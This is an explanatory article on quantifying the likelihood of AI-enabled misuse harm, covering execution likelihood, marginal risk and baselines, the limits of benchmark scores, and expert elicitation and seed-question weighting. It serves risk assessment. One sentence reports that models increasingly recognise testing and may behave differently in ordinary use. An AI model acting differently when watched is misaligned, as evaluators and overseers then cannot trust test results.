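# Estimating how likely AI-enabled harms are to be carried out: expert elicitation, seed questions and uplift trials

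## What probability is being estimated

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give answers that could help a person commit fraud, break into a computer network or build a weapon. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers test for this by sending models harmful requests and grading the answers. The grades assess only the text, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on who reads it, whether they act on it and whether they succeed. Estimating the likelihood of such harm is a young field that takes most of its methods from older work, including nuclear engineering, intelligence analysis and medical trials.

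Regulators have begun to ask for such estimates. Developers can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to analyse each large-scale risk from their models, and the analysis must include an estimate of the risk. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says this means assessing the probability and severity of every risk the developer has identified. Probability is usually harder to estimate than severity, partly because people use the word "probability" for several different quantities.

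### From an answer to a harm

When someone asks a model for a message that impersonates a bank and the model writes one, several things must still happen before anyone loses money. The message has to be good enough to use. The person needs a list of targets, a way to send the message and an account to receive the money. They also have to attempt the fraud, and some people who ask are only curious or are testing the model. The attempt has to get past spam filters, the bank's checks and any suspicion from the recipient. If it succeeds, the loss may be forty dollars or someone's savings.

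Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, divide this path into four stages: someone gets past the model's safeguards, the model provides useful information, the user carries out the instructions, and harm results. In their view researchers have studied every stage except the user's part. They call the missing quantity *execution likelihood*, the probability that a harm is carried out, given the model's response, and they build a measure on it:

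expected harm = severity × Pr(execution | response)

The vertical bar means "given". Execution covers everything between the text on the screen and the harm, so for a usable answer the probability breaks down further:

Pr(execution | response) = Pr(has the means) × Pr(attempts, given the means) × Pr(succeeds, given an attempt)

With invented numbers, if half of the people who receive such a message have the means to use it, one in fifty of those tries, and one attempt in ten works, the execution likelihood is 1 in 1,000. If a success costs the victim $2,000, the expected harm of that one answer is $2. The steps need not be independent, but the evaluator must estimate each probability given that all the earlier steps have happened. For example, someone who has already bought a target list is much more likely to try than the average person who asks, so an evaluator who uses the average will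 underestimate the likelihood.

Chen and colleagues did not observe any of these frequencies. In their labelling study, a language model rated each request from 1 to 5 for severity and for the cost of carrying it out, and they took a higher cost to mean a lower likelihood. Ratings like these can rank requests, but multiplying them does not give a probability or a sum of money, because a severity of 4 might be twice as bad as a 2 or a thousand times as bad. The problem is common. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard test sets for models) in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

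### Yearly risk and marginal risk

The $2 belongs to a single response. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the harm to expect over, say, a year of use. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the nonprofit SaferAI, build that figure from four risk factors:

yearly risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

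*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product but merges the first two factors into the number of attempts per year. Its unit is therefore the attempt rather than the response. One attempt at fraud may draw on a hundred responses or none, so multiplying the harm per response by the number of chats would count some frauds many times and miss others.

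*Marginal risk* is the risk with the model minus the risk without it. It measures what the model has changed, which neither the probability for one response nor the yearly risk shows. A response can have a high execution likelihood and a marginal risk near zero if the person could have written the same text without the model. Fraudsters, for example, wrote letters before there were chatbots, and could find examples in books and through search engines. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this comparison central to the debate about models that anyone can download, and concluded that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available.

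An estimate of the risk a model adds also depends on the baseline it is measured against. Books and search engines are one baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists others that developers use or could use: human performance on the same task, the state of the world in some earlier year, the developer's own previous model, or a competitor's model. The choice can determine the conclusion. If five models in a row each raise the risk by 10% over the one before, none looks alarming against its predecessor, yet the fifth leaves the risk 61% above where it began. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about stating which kind of baseline they use. A fixed baseline captures the cumulative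 increase, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) points out that it could hold back a developer whose competitors go ahead.

Marginal risk is generally easier to estimate than absolute (total) risk because, according to Williams and colleagues, catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, while a comparison can be informative even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. But a regulator deciding whether the total risk has become unacceptable needs an estimate of that total, and a series of small differences will not provide that estimate unless they are all measured from the same baseline.

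### A worked example

Suppose five people each try a certain fraud twice a year, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2,000. The expected loss is 5 × 2 × 0.01 × $2,000, or $200 a year. Now suppose a thousand people each try the same fraud 500 times a year. The table shows both schemes with and without a model. All the numbers are invented.

| Scheme | Actors | Attempts per actor per year | Chance of success | Expected yearly harm |
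|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no model | 5 | 2 | 1% | $200 |
| Small, model doubles success | 5 | 2 | 2% | $400 |
| Large, no model | 1,000 | 500 | 1% | $10 million |
| Large, model doubles success | 1,000 | 500 | 2% | $20 million |
| Large, model multiplies attempts by ten | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1% | $100 million |

The *risk ratio* is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. It is 2 in both schemes where the model doubles the success rate, but the marginal risk is $200 in the small scheme and $10 million in the large one. In the last row, the marginal risk is $90 million even though the model doesn't change the chance of success. The model only lets each fraudster send more messages, so an experiment that measured success rates alone would find no effect.

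Risk can be large even when attempts are rare. If there are ten attempts a year to cause a harm of $5 billion, raising each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 2% adds $500 million a year in expected harm. For harms this large, analysts often state the chance of at least one success in the year, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*. In this example, that chance rises from 9.6% to 18.3%.

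Multiplying averages can also mislead. Imagine that in a year, 90 novices try once each and never succeed, while 10 professionals try 100 times each and succeed 5% of the time. Together they produce 50 successes. The average person makes 10.9 attempts and has a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, so multiplying the averages gives 100 × 10.9 × 0.005, or about 5. Murray and colleagues partly address this by building a separate model for each combination of actor, target and type of attack. They acknowledge that they do not capture every link between the factors. For example, more people may try once success becomes more likely.

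The choice of baseline alone can greatly change the estimated harm. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. They use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide damage from cybercrime. An AI model that raised losses by 1% would add $166 million to the FBI's figure or $5 billion to the global one.

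### Why test scores are not probabilities of harm

A capability score measures how well a model performs a set of tasks, and a refusal rate measures how often it declines harmful requests. Both are usually reported as percentages, but these describe only the tasks and prompts chosen for the test, so they are not probabilities of unsafe behaviour in use. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, and that some presented these rates as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. The risk also depends on how often users make harmful requests. Suppose two chat services use models that each answer 2% of the harmful prompts in a test. One message in a thousand is harmful on the first service, and one in ten thousand on the second. If real requests resemble the test prompts, the first service will give 20 harmful answers per million messages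 and the second will give 2. Yu and colleagues made a conversion of this kind and also found that similar scores could imply a tenfold difference in risk. Such a conversion still doesn't estimate how many harmful answers lead to actual harm.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures three properties of twelve commercial models: their knowledge of hazardous chemistry and biology, how well they keep to their rules under pressure, and how usable their answers are when they comply. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they kept to their rules. Knowledge scores alone therefore overstate the danger, since a model may refuse to help. A high refusal rate can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that refuses nearly every request may still give real help in the few cases where it answers. Even with all three measurements, Jin and colleagues write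 that dangerous capability "does not measure realized harm", which also depends on the user's intent and the setting. They use the scores only to rank models, not as absolute measures, because the language model that graded the answers scored them about 18 to 24 points higher, out of 100, than three human experts did.

A capability score bears mostly on one of the four factors, the chance of success, and only indirectly. It does not measure how many people want to commit the crime. The test may also be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently in ordinary use.

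### Checking an estimate of something rare

Suppose one expert puts the chance of some catastrophic misuse at 1% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and ten years pass without it happening. The first estimate gave that outcome a probability of about 90% and the second about 99%, so the result gives little reason to prefer one estimate over the other, even though they differ by a factor of ten. Weather forecasters face the same problem. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on forecasting heavy rain, explains that no single outcome can prove a forecast right or wrong unless the forecast was 0% or 100%. Checking forecasts therefore takes many cases, and even a full year of data included few of the heaviest downpours.

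They check *calibration* over many cases, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Calibration is a minimum requirement, and *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) distinguishes it from being informative. If five of a hundred events happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated but has given no help in predicting which five.

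Another problem is that a good overall score under common scoring rules is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare harms such as catastrophes. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin flips scores about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin flips gets a better score, about 0.1.

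Estimates usually start from a *base rate*, which is how often an event has happened in a comparable class of cases. Murray and colleagues rely heavily on base rates for the risk without AI. For some harms the count is zero, which is still slightly informative. If an event has not happened in thirty years, a steady yearly chance of 10% is hard to believe, because it would produce such a record only about 4% of the time. But the record is easily consistent with a yearly chance of either 1% or 0.01%, and it mostly covers years before today's models existed.

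Estimators usually give a range, because a single number would not show how much is unknown. A *quantile* is the value below which an estimator places a given share of the probability. If someone's 5% quantile for yearly losses is $100 billion, they see a 5% chance that the true figure is lower. The 5% and 95% quantiles form a 90% uncertainty interval. For example, the estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in losses a year has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Calibration applies to intervals too, since about nine in ten of a well-calibrated estimator's 90% intervals should contain the true value.

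*Superforecasters* are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The name comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes how researchers picked out the top performers each year and put them together in teams. Their accuracy held up across hundreds of questions, so it was probably not just luck. That record mostly concerns geopolitical events, though, and superforecasters have found AI harder to predict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of a tournament on existential risks, found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress even more than specialists had.

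### Which evidence informs which factor

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds many recorded incidents of fraud and cyberattacks, but mainly capability tests and expert assessments for catastrophic risks. Records of real misuse are the best evidence of how many actors there are and how many attempts they make, and loss data can show how much harm each successful attempt causes. Misuse records are less useful for estimating the chance of success, because victims seldom report failed attempts.

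Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who have only other resources. They measure the chance of success directly, though usually for one step or for a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. They are expensive, and Murray and colleagues note that their results go out of date quickly as new models appear. They also cannot show how many people outside the laboratory will attempt the harm.

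Panels of experts can estimate any of the four factors, including those that nobody can observe, so it is important to know how good their estimates are. Researchers can partly test this by asking the experts seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have true answers that are or will be known. Language models can make the same kinds of estimate far more cheaply, and their estimates need the same checks.

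## How structured expert elicitation works

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining and combining experts' numerical judgements. Analysts use it when they need a number and have too little data to calculate one. The Delphi method, the IDEA protocol and the Sheffield method (SHELF) are three common procedures. In all three, experts first write down their estimates alone, then learn what the others think, and then give new estimates. The procedures differ mainly in how much the experts talk to one another and whether the experts or a formula produce the final number.

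IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It grew out of Australian government work on invasive species and diseases, and Murray and colleagues chose it for their models of AI-enabled cybercrime. The steps below follow IDEA, with the other two methods described where they differ.

### Choosing the experts

Eminence is a poor guide to which experts will estimate well. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict 14 quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and the density of a coral-eating starfish. They later scored the predictions for 13 of these quantities against measurements. Years of experience, job title and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy. Some of the most accurate participants were people no colleague had recommended. Most of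 the 76 had a background in ecology, though, so the result doesn't show that knowledge of the field is unnecessary.

IDEA organisers therefore accept anyone who can understand the questions, and they look for variety in training and background. If people make different mistakes, averaging their answers partly cancels the errors. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that five to twelve people are usually enough. In a smaller group, one odd answer can shift the average a lot, and beyond twelve, each new member adds little. In the reef study, the average of all 58 people who finished was no better than that of a typical group of five to nine.

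Averaging does not remove an error that most of the panel shares. Suppose half the people in a field put the yearly chance of some harm at 5% and the other half put it at 0.1%. A panel with eight people from the first group and two from the second would have a mean estimate of about 4%. With the proportions reversed, the mean would be about 1.1%. People who already worry about a danger may be more willing to spend days estimating it, and organisers who rely on recommendations may recruit people who all know one another. Organisers can limit the problem by publishing their selection criteria and recruiting from both groups. They can also report every individual estimate beside the average, so that readers can see any split. When experts belong to schools of thought that disagree widely, some analysts prefer not to combine the estimates. Hanea and colleagues' list of open research questions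 includes how to identify good experts in advance and how diverse a panel must be.

### Wording the question

A usable question specifies the place, the period, the unit and the source that will settle the answer. "How likely is AI to help fraudsters?" specifies none of these, so no one could check an answer to it. A checkable version is "Of every 1,000 attempts at this type of fraud against customers of UK banks in 2027, how many will succeed, according to the banks' own records?" *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) recommends counts like this over percentages, because people interpret counts more consistently. It also recommends that at least two specialists from outside the panel review the draft questions. Careful review can still miss problems: in one elicitation study about reefs, two of the 14 questions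 turned out to be ambiguous even though the agencies that collect the reef data had checked them.

Questions about AI are harder to define precisely because they often concern models that do not exist yet. Murray and colleagues name a task from a benchmark and tell the expert to imagine a model for which this is the hardest task it can reliably solve. They ask for the chance that a certain kind of criminal group, using that model, would complete one step of an attack. This wording links the estimate to something evaluators can measure. But no real model's abilities end exactly at one task, so future events can test the estimate only roughly.

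### The first estimate

Each expert researches the question privately and may consult anyone except the other panel members. The expert then answers four questions, in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts choose different confidence levels, so their ranges are not directly comparable. An analyst rescales them to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. If *L* is the lowest value, *U* the highest, *B* the best guess, *C* the expert's stated confidence and *S* the common level, then:

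new lower bound = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

new upper bound = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Suppose an expert estimates that a gang makes 200 attempts a year, with a plausible range of 100 to 500, and is 60% confident in that range. Rescaling to 80% confidence multiplies the distance from 200 to each end of the range by 80/60, which gives a range of about 67 to 600.

The rescaling formula works less well for small probabilities. If an expert's best guess is 1%, with a range of 0.2% to 3% and 50% confidence, the new lower bound is −0.28%. The analyst has to raise it to zero, although the expert thought anything below 0.2% implausible. In their guide, Hemming and colleagues defend the formula as a simple way to let experts compare their ranges. Experts who dislike their rescaled range can change it in the second round.

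The fourth question is also a problem when the panel is estimating the probability of a single event. A success rate over 1,000 frauds has a true value that a range can contain or miss, but a particular catastrophe either happens in 2027 or doesn't, so it is unclear what the expert would be 80% confident about. For single events, IDEA organisers therefore ask only for the two bounds and the best guess. Hanea and colleagues advise using only the best guess in later calculations, since the bounds are mainly meant to make the expert think. Murray and colleagues ask all four questions for probabilities too, which is easier to defend for the success rate of a common attack than for a one-off disaster.

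### Discussion and revision

A facilitator then sends the experts a graph of all their estimates, labelled with code names, along with the reasons they gave. The facilitator asks what could make the true value very high or very low, and the experts question one another's evidence. Afterwards, each expert gives a second private estimate.

An example in the guide shows how much one misunderstanding can distort a group's estimate. A group estimated how many starfish a survey boat would count per two-minute tow. All but one of the experts said 0.5 or fewer, but the remaining answer was so high that it raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates, including the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32, compared with the 0.14 that the survey found.

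In a traditional Delphi study, experts see anonymous summaries of one another's answers and revise their own over two or more rounds, without ever talking directly. In SHELF, they discuss their answers with each other. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a one-day SHELF workshop he ran for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health, in which five experts estimated how many long-term illnesses people over 85 would have in 2035. Each expert privately wrote down a plausible range, then a median (a value the truth is equally likely to fall above or below), and then the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. The group then compared answers, argued about the evidence and settled on one probability distribution.

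| Method | Do the experts meet? | Do they seek consensus? | How are the answers combined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Usually not; they exchange anonymous answers | Not necessarily, though some versions continue until answers agree or stop changing | By formula, often a simple average |
| IDEA | They discuss in person, by phone or online | No | By formula, usually a simple average |
| SHELF | Yes, in a workshop or by video | Yes | The group agrees on one distribution |

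In SHELF, the facilitator asks the group to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so experts can reach consensus while still holding different opinions. O'Hagan, who helped develop SHELF, argues that discussion makes better use of what the experts know, and that an average produced by formula may be nobody's actual belief. He concedes that a group's answer may also be a compromise rather than a belief. Nobody has compared the methods in a large experiment, so organisers often choose based on the resources each requires. The reef study took five weeks by email and telephone. Elicitation about AI takes more work because each expert has to estimate many factors at several levels of AI capability. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert for a single risk model.

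### Combining the estimates

When a formula combines the experts' estimates, the choice of formula can matter more than any one expert's estimate. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of some harm at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The analyst could take the mean, the median or the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. To calculate the geometric mean, the analyst multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. The table shows all three results and how they change when one expert gives an extreme answer.

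| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% | 0.76% | 0.5% | 0.46% |
| Highest estimate is 20% instead of 2% | 4.36% | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| Lowest estimate is one in a million instead of 0.1% | 0.74% | 0.5% | 0.12% |

One high outlier multiplies the mean by almost six and leaves the median unchanged. If the harm would cost $1 billion, the expected yearly loss in the second row is $43.6 million by the mean, $7.5 million by the geometric mean and $5 million by the median. A low outlier hardly changes the mean but cuts the geometric mean to a quarter of its value, and a single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

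The best way to average the estimates depends on why an outlier disagrees. If each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, the mean is the correct probability to use. If the outlier has misread the question, the median is safer, but it would also ignore a lone expert who knows something the others don't. The IDEA guide therefore advises analysts to bring outliers into the discussion and remove only those that are clearly impossible. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, point out that analysts rarely test their choice of average, which leaves room for their own bias. An analyst who chooses the method after seeing the estimates can choose whichever gives the answer they want, so it is better to fix the method beforehand. Another option is to give more weight to experts who did well on seed questions.

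Combining ranges raises a similar problem. IDEA analysts usually average all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. If one expert's range is 1% to 2% and another's is 12% to 20%, the result is 6.5% to 11%, which contains no value that either expert thought plausible. Analysts can instead turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution and average the distributions, which keeps both views. According to the IDEA guide, studies that drew on 73 past elicitations found that averaging the bounds performed poorly by comparison. The guide still recommends averaging the bounds for now, because experts understand the method easily and it needs no assumptions about the shape of each expert's distribution.

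### Overconfidence and the four-part question

The ranges experts give tend to be too narrow. O'Hagan cites studies in which as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value. He notes that researchers may have caused some of this shortfall by favouring questions with surprising answers.

The four-part question is meant to reduce this overconfidence. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested it in three studies with 79 epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists, who predicted disease rates or the sizes of marine animal populations. The experts' 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, closer to 80% than earlier research had found. Two of the studies compared this format with one in which the researchers set the confidence level. Letting experts state their own level reduced overconfidence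 by 0.61 standard deviations, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be tiny or very large.

The order of the questions seems to matter less. Advocates of the format believe people make a better best guess if they consider the extremes first. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 550 adults to give their best guess either before or after the range and confidence rating. Guessing last lowered the average error from about 22 percentage points to about 20, but only one of nine separate comparisons was statistically significant. Order made no detectable difference to the ranges, and the rescaled 80% intervals contained the truth only 62% to 67% of the time. The participants were members of the public answering general questions online, so experts might respond differently.

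To check whether an expert's range is too narrow, SHELF facilitators ask the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside it. If the report would be believable, the range should be wider. Practice may also help. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports that less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence in a forecasting tournament on American college football with 153 business students. Combining several people's intervals helps too. Park and Budescu reanalysed two earlier data sets and found that several simple ways of doing this reduced overconfidence.

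### Anchoring and availability

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. O'Hagan tested it on about 180 people who attended his courses by asking about the number of Muslims recorded in the 2011 census of England and Wales. Half gave the probability that the number was above 8 million and then the probability that it was above 2 million. The other half answered in the reverse order. People who saw the 8 million figure first gave higher probabilities on both questions, and the pattern held in each of the ten courses, with one exception.

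When the organisers of a panel on AI misuse supply a baseline, they risk anchoring the experts' estimates to it. An expert who reads that 10% of attacks succeed without AI may adjust too little when estimating the success rate with AI. Murray and colleagues ran a small check on a related problem, whether an expert would notice false baselines. They asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and the expert objected to all three. This result is reassuring about gross errors, but the check involved only one person, and an expert who can spot a false baseline may still adjust too little from a plausible one.

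The IDEA guide recommends holding back background data until after the first estimates, so that experts don't anchor on it. This makes it harder to control the availability heuristic, which leads people to judge an event more likely if examples come to mind easily. For example, people tend to overrate the danger of plane crashes compared with car crashes. A widely reported AI-assisted attack could have the same effect on a panel. SHELF organisers counter this by giving everyone a dossier of the relevant evidence before the first estimate, so that experts also consider less memorable cases, but the numbers in the dossier can act as anchors. A compromise is to collect private estimates both before and after the experts see the data, which at least shows how far the data moved them.

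### Splitting a scenario and judging small probabilities

Estimates also depend on how finely the organisers divide the possibilities, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. In a 1978 experiment that O'Hagan describes, people assigned probabilities to reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers merged several reasons into "all other problems", people gave higher probabilities to the ones still listed. O'Hagan saw a similar pattern when course participants predicted China's medal total at the next summer Olympics. The category "less than 60" received an average probability of 7.7%, but when he split it in two, the parts together received 10.4%. The sample was small, but the effect was in the same direction as in the 1978 experiment.

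Splitting an attack into steps also compounds small errors. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 35% of the time. An expert who estimates 85% for every step would put the whole attack at about 20%. Murray and colleagues still favour some splitting, since narrow steps are easier to think about and to match to a benchmark, but they warn that a detailed list of steps leaves out routes an expert would have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole. They stop splitting once an expert can estimate a step, and they leave a step whole if data exist on how often it succeeds. Analysts can also ask for the overall probability separately and investigate if it differs greatly from the product of the step probabilities.

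Very small probabilities are hard to judge even without splitting. O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow Airport. Some gave a journey time they were 95% sure not to exceed, and others gave one they were "almost sure" not to exceed. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. They seem to have treated 95% as meaning "very likely", and would perhaps have given the same answer for 99%. For a catastrophic harm, the expected loss is five times as large at a 5% chance as at a 1% chance.

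When experts estimate a quantity, SHELF avoids the difficulty of judging small probabilities by asking for medians and quartiles, which only require experts to judge whether two ranges are equally likely. This doesn't help when the quantity being estimated is itself a small probability. Asking for a count, such as successes per 10,000 attempts, makes the difference between 1% and 0.1% easier to see. Analysts can also break a rare event into steps that are each fairly likely, but splitting it this way introduces errors of its own.

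### Group pressure and whether discussion helps

Discussion can make a panel's estimates worse. Junior members may defer to senior ones, and a confident speaker may win the argument without knowing more. Groups that aim for agreement can also become overconfident, a pattern psychologists call groupthink. IDEA reduces these pressures with private first estimates and code names, and it doesn't require members to agree at the end. SHELF depends more on the facilitator, who draws out quiet members and restrains dominant ones. O'Hagan also advises against inviting anyone who would defer to another member or who holds opinions too firmly. On a subject as divided as AI risk, excluding people with firm opinions could remove both extremes, or only one if the organiser regards the other as reasonable.

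The reef study offers some of the most detailed evidence on how discussion affects people's estimates. The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight groups, and 58 people completed both rounds. There was little sign of group pressure, as the typical participant changed only three of 13 best guesses. Of the 44 people who changed at least one guess, 36 became more accurate overall.

The gains for whole groups were smaller. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues used an error score that runs from 0 to about 0.3, where lower is better. Before discussion, the median score was 0.042 for individuals and about 0.03 for groups, so averaging alone removed roughly a quarter of the error. Discussion and revision lowered the groups' median slightly, to 0.027. When a group's average moved, it moved closer to the truth 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. The groups' 80% intervals improved more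 clearly, containing the truth for 69% of the questions before discussion and 77% after.

The study had no control group that revised its estimates without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions twice. Hanea and colleagues report similar results from other IDEA experiments and conclude that discussion usually improves a group's judgement. They cite only one test of SHELF's accuracy, in which the answer three experts agreed on was better than any of their first estimates. The reef questions were also easier than most questions about AI misuse, because they concerned things that scientists measure regularly and none were about the probability of a rare event.

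## Testing experts with seed questions

The reef researchers could score their panel because scientists later measured what it had predicted. But nobody will measure most of the quantities in a model of AI misuse before a developer or regulator has to act on them. Organisers can instead test experts indirectly with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. They can use the results to decide how much weight to give each expert's other answers.

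Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of testing experts with seed questions in the 1980s. He called it the Classical Model because its test comes from classical statistics. Analysts have since used it to assess the risks from volcanic eruptions, nuclear accidents, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets.

### Scoring an expert

For every question, each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile, which divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true value falls below the lowest number for 5% of the questions, between the lowest and the middle number for 45%, between the middle and the highest for another 45%, and above the highest for 5%.

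The first score, *statistical accuracy*, compares these expected shares with what happened. For *M* seed questions, let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the shares of true answers that fell in each bin, and *p*₁ to *p*₄ the expected shares of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Then:

test statistic = 2*M* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin adds nothing. The statistic is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones and grows as they diverge. For a well-calibrated expert who answers many unrelated questions, it follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Statistical accuracy is the p-value from that distribution, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. Higher scores are better, and a score near zero means that chance is a poor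 explanation for the expert's misses.

An expert could do well on this score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The second score, *information*, therefore measures how concentrated the expert's answers are. The analyst first fixes a full range for the question, usually from the lowest to the highest number that anyone gave, plus a margin of 10% at each end. For seed questions the range must also include the true answer, and for percentages it can simply be 0 to 100. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the fractions of this range that the expert's four bins take up, then for one question:

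information = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

The score is zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range, and it rises as the expert packs more probability into less space. The analyst averages it over all the seeds and multiplies the two scores:

weight = statistical accuracy × information, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off

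The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' probability distributions. According to Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, the cut-off means that experts can expect the most weight in the long run by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine how high the cut-off should be, so the software tries the possible values and keeps the one whose combined distribution scores best on the seeds. A common variant uses the information score for each question instead of the average score, so an expert who is unsure about one topic can give a wide range and count for less there.

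### A worked example

Two experts answer ten seed questions about percentages, such as the success rates of different frauds. Expert A's ranges are too narrow. Three true answers fall below A's 5% quantile, three between the 5% and 50% quantiles, two between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and two above the 95% quantile. Half of the answers are therefore outside ranges that should contain nine in ten. A's test statistic is:

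20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 4) = 10.6

This has a p-value of about 0.014 on the chi-squared curve. Expert B's four bins contain one, four, four and one true answers. Ten answers cannot split exactly into 5% and 45% shares, so B's score of 0.83 is the highest possible on ten seeds.

For the information score, we assume that A typically answers 40%, 50% and 60%, and B typically answers 30%, 50% and 70%, on a range from 0 to 100.

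| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of true answers in the four bins | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 |
| Test statistic | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.014 | 0.83 |
| Information | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy × information | 0.016 | 0.456 |
| Share of the weight, no cut-off | 3% | 97% |
| Share of the weight, cut-off at 0.05 | 0% | 100% |

Expert A's narrower ranges earn twice expert B's information score, but A would need an information score of about 33 to match B's overall weight. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, looked at 322 experts from older studies and found information scores between 0.25 and 3.81. Accuracy scores vary far more, so they mostly determine how much weight each expert gets, while information scores separate experts who are about equally accurate.

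The weights can change the answer a lot. Suppose the two experts then estimate what share of attacks of some kind would succeed with a new model. A's quantiles are 30%, 40% and 50%, and B's are 5%, 15% and 40%. A's distribution gives a 95% chance that more than 30% of attacks would succeed, and B's gives 23%. Combining the distributions with equal weights gives 59%, while using the weights from the seed questions, without a cut-off, gives 25%.

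### What ten questions can show

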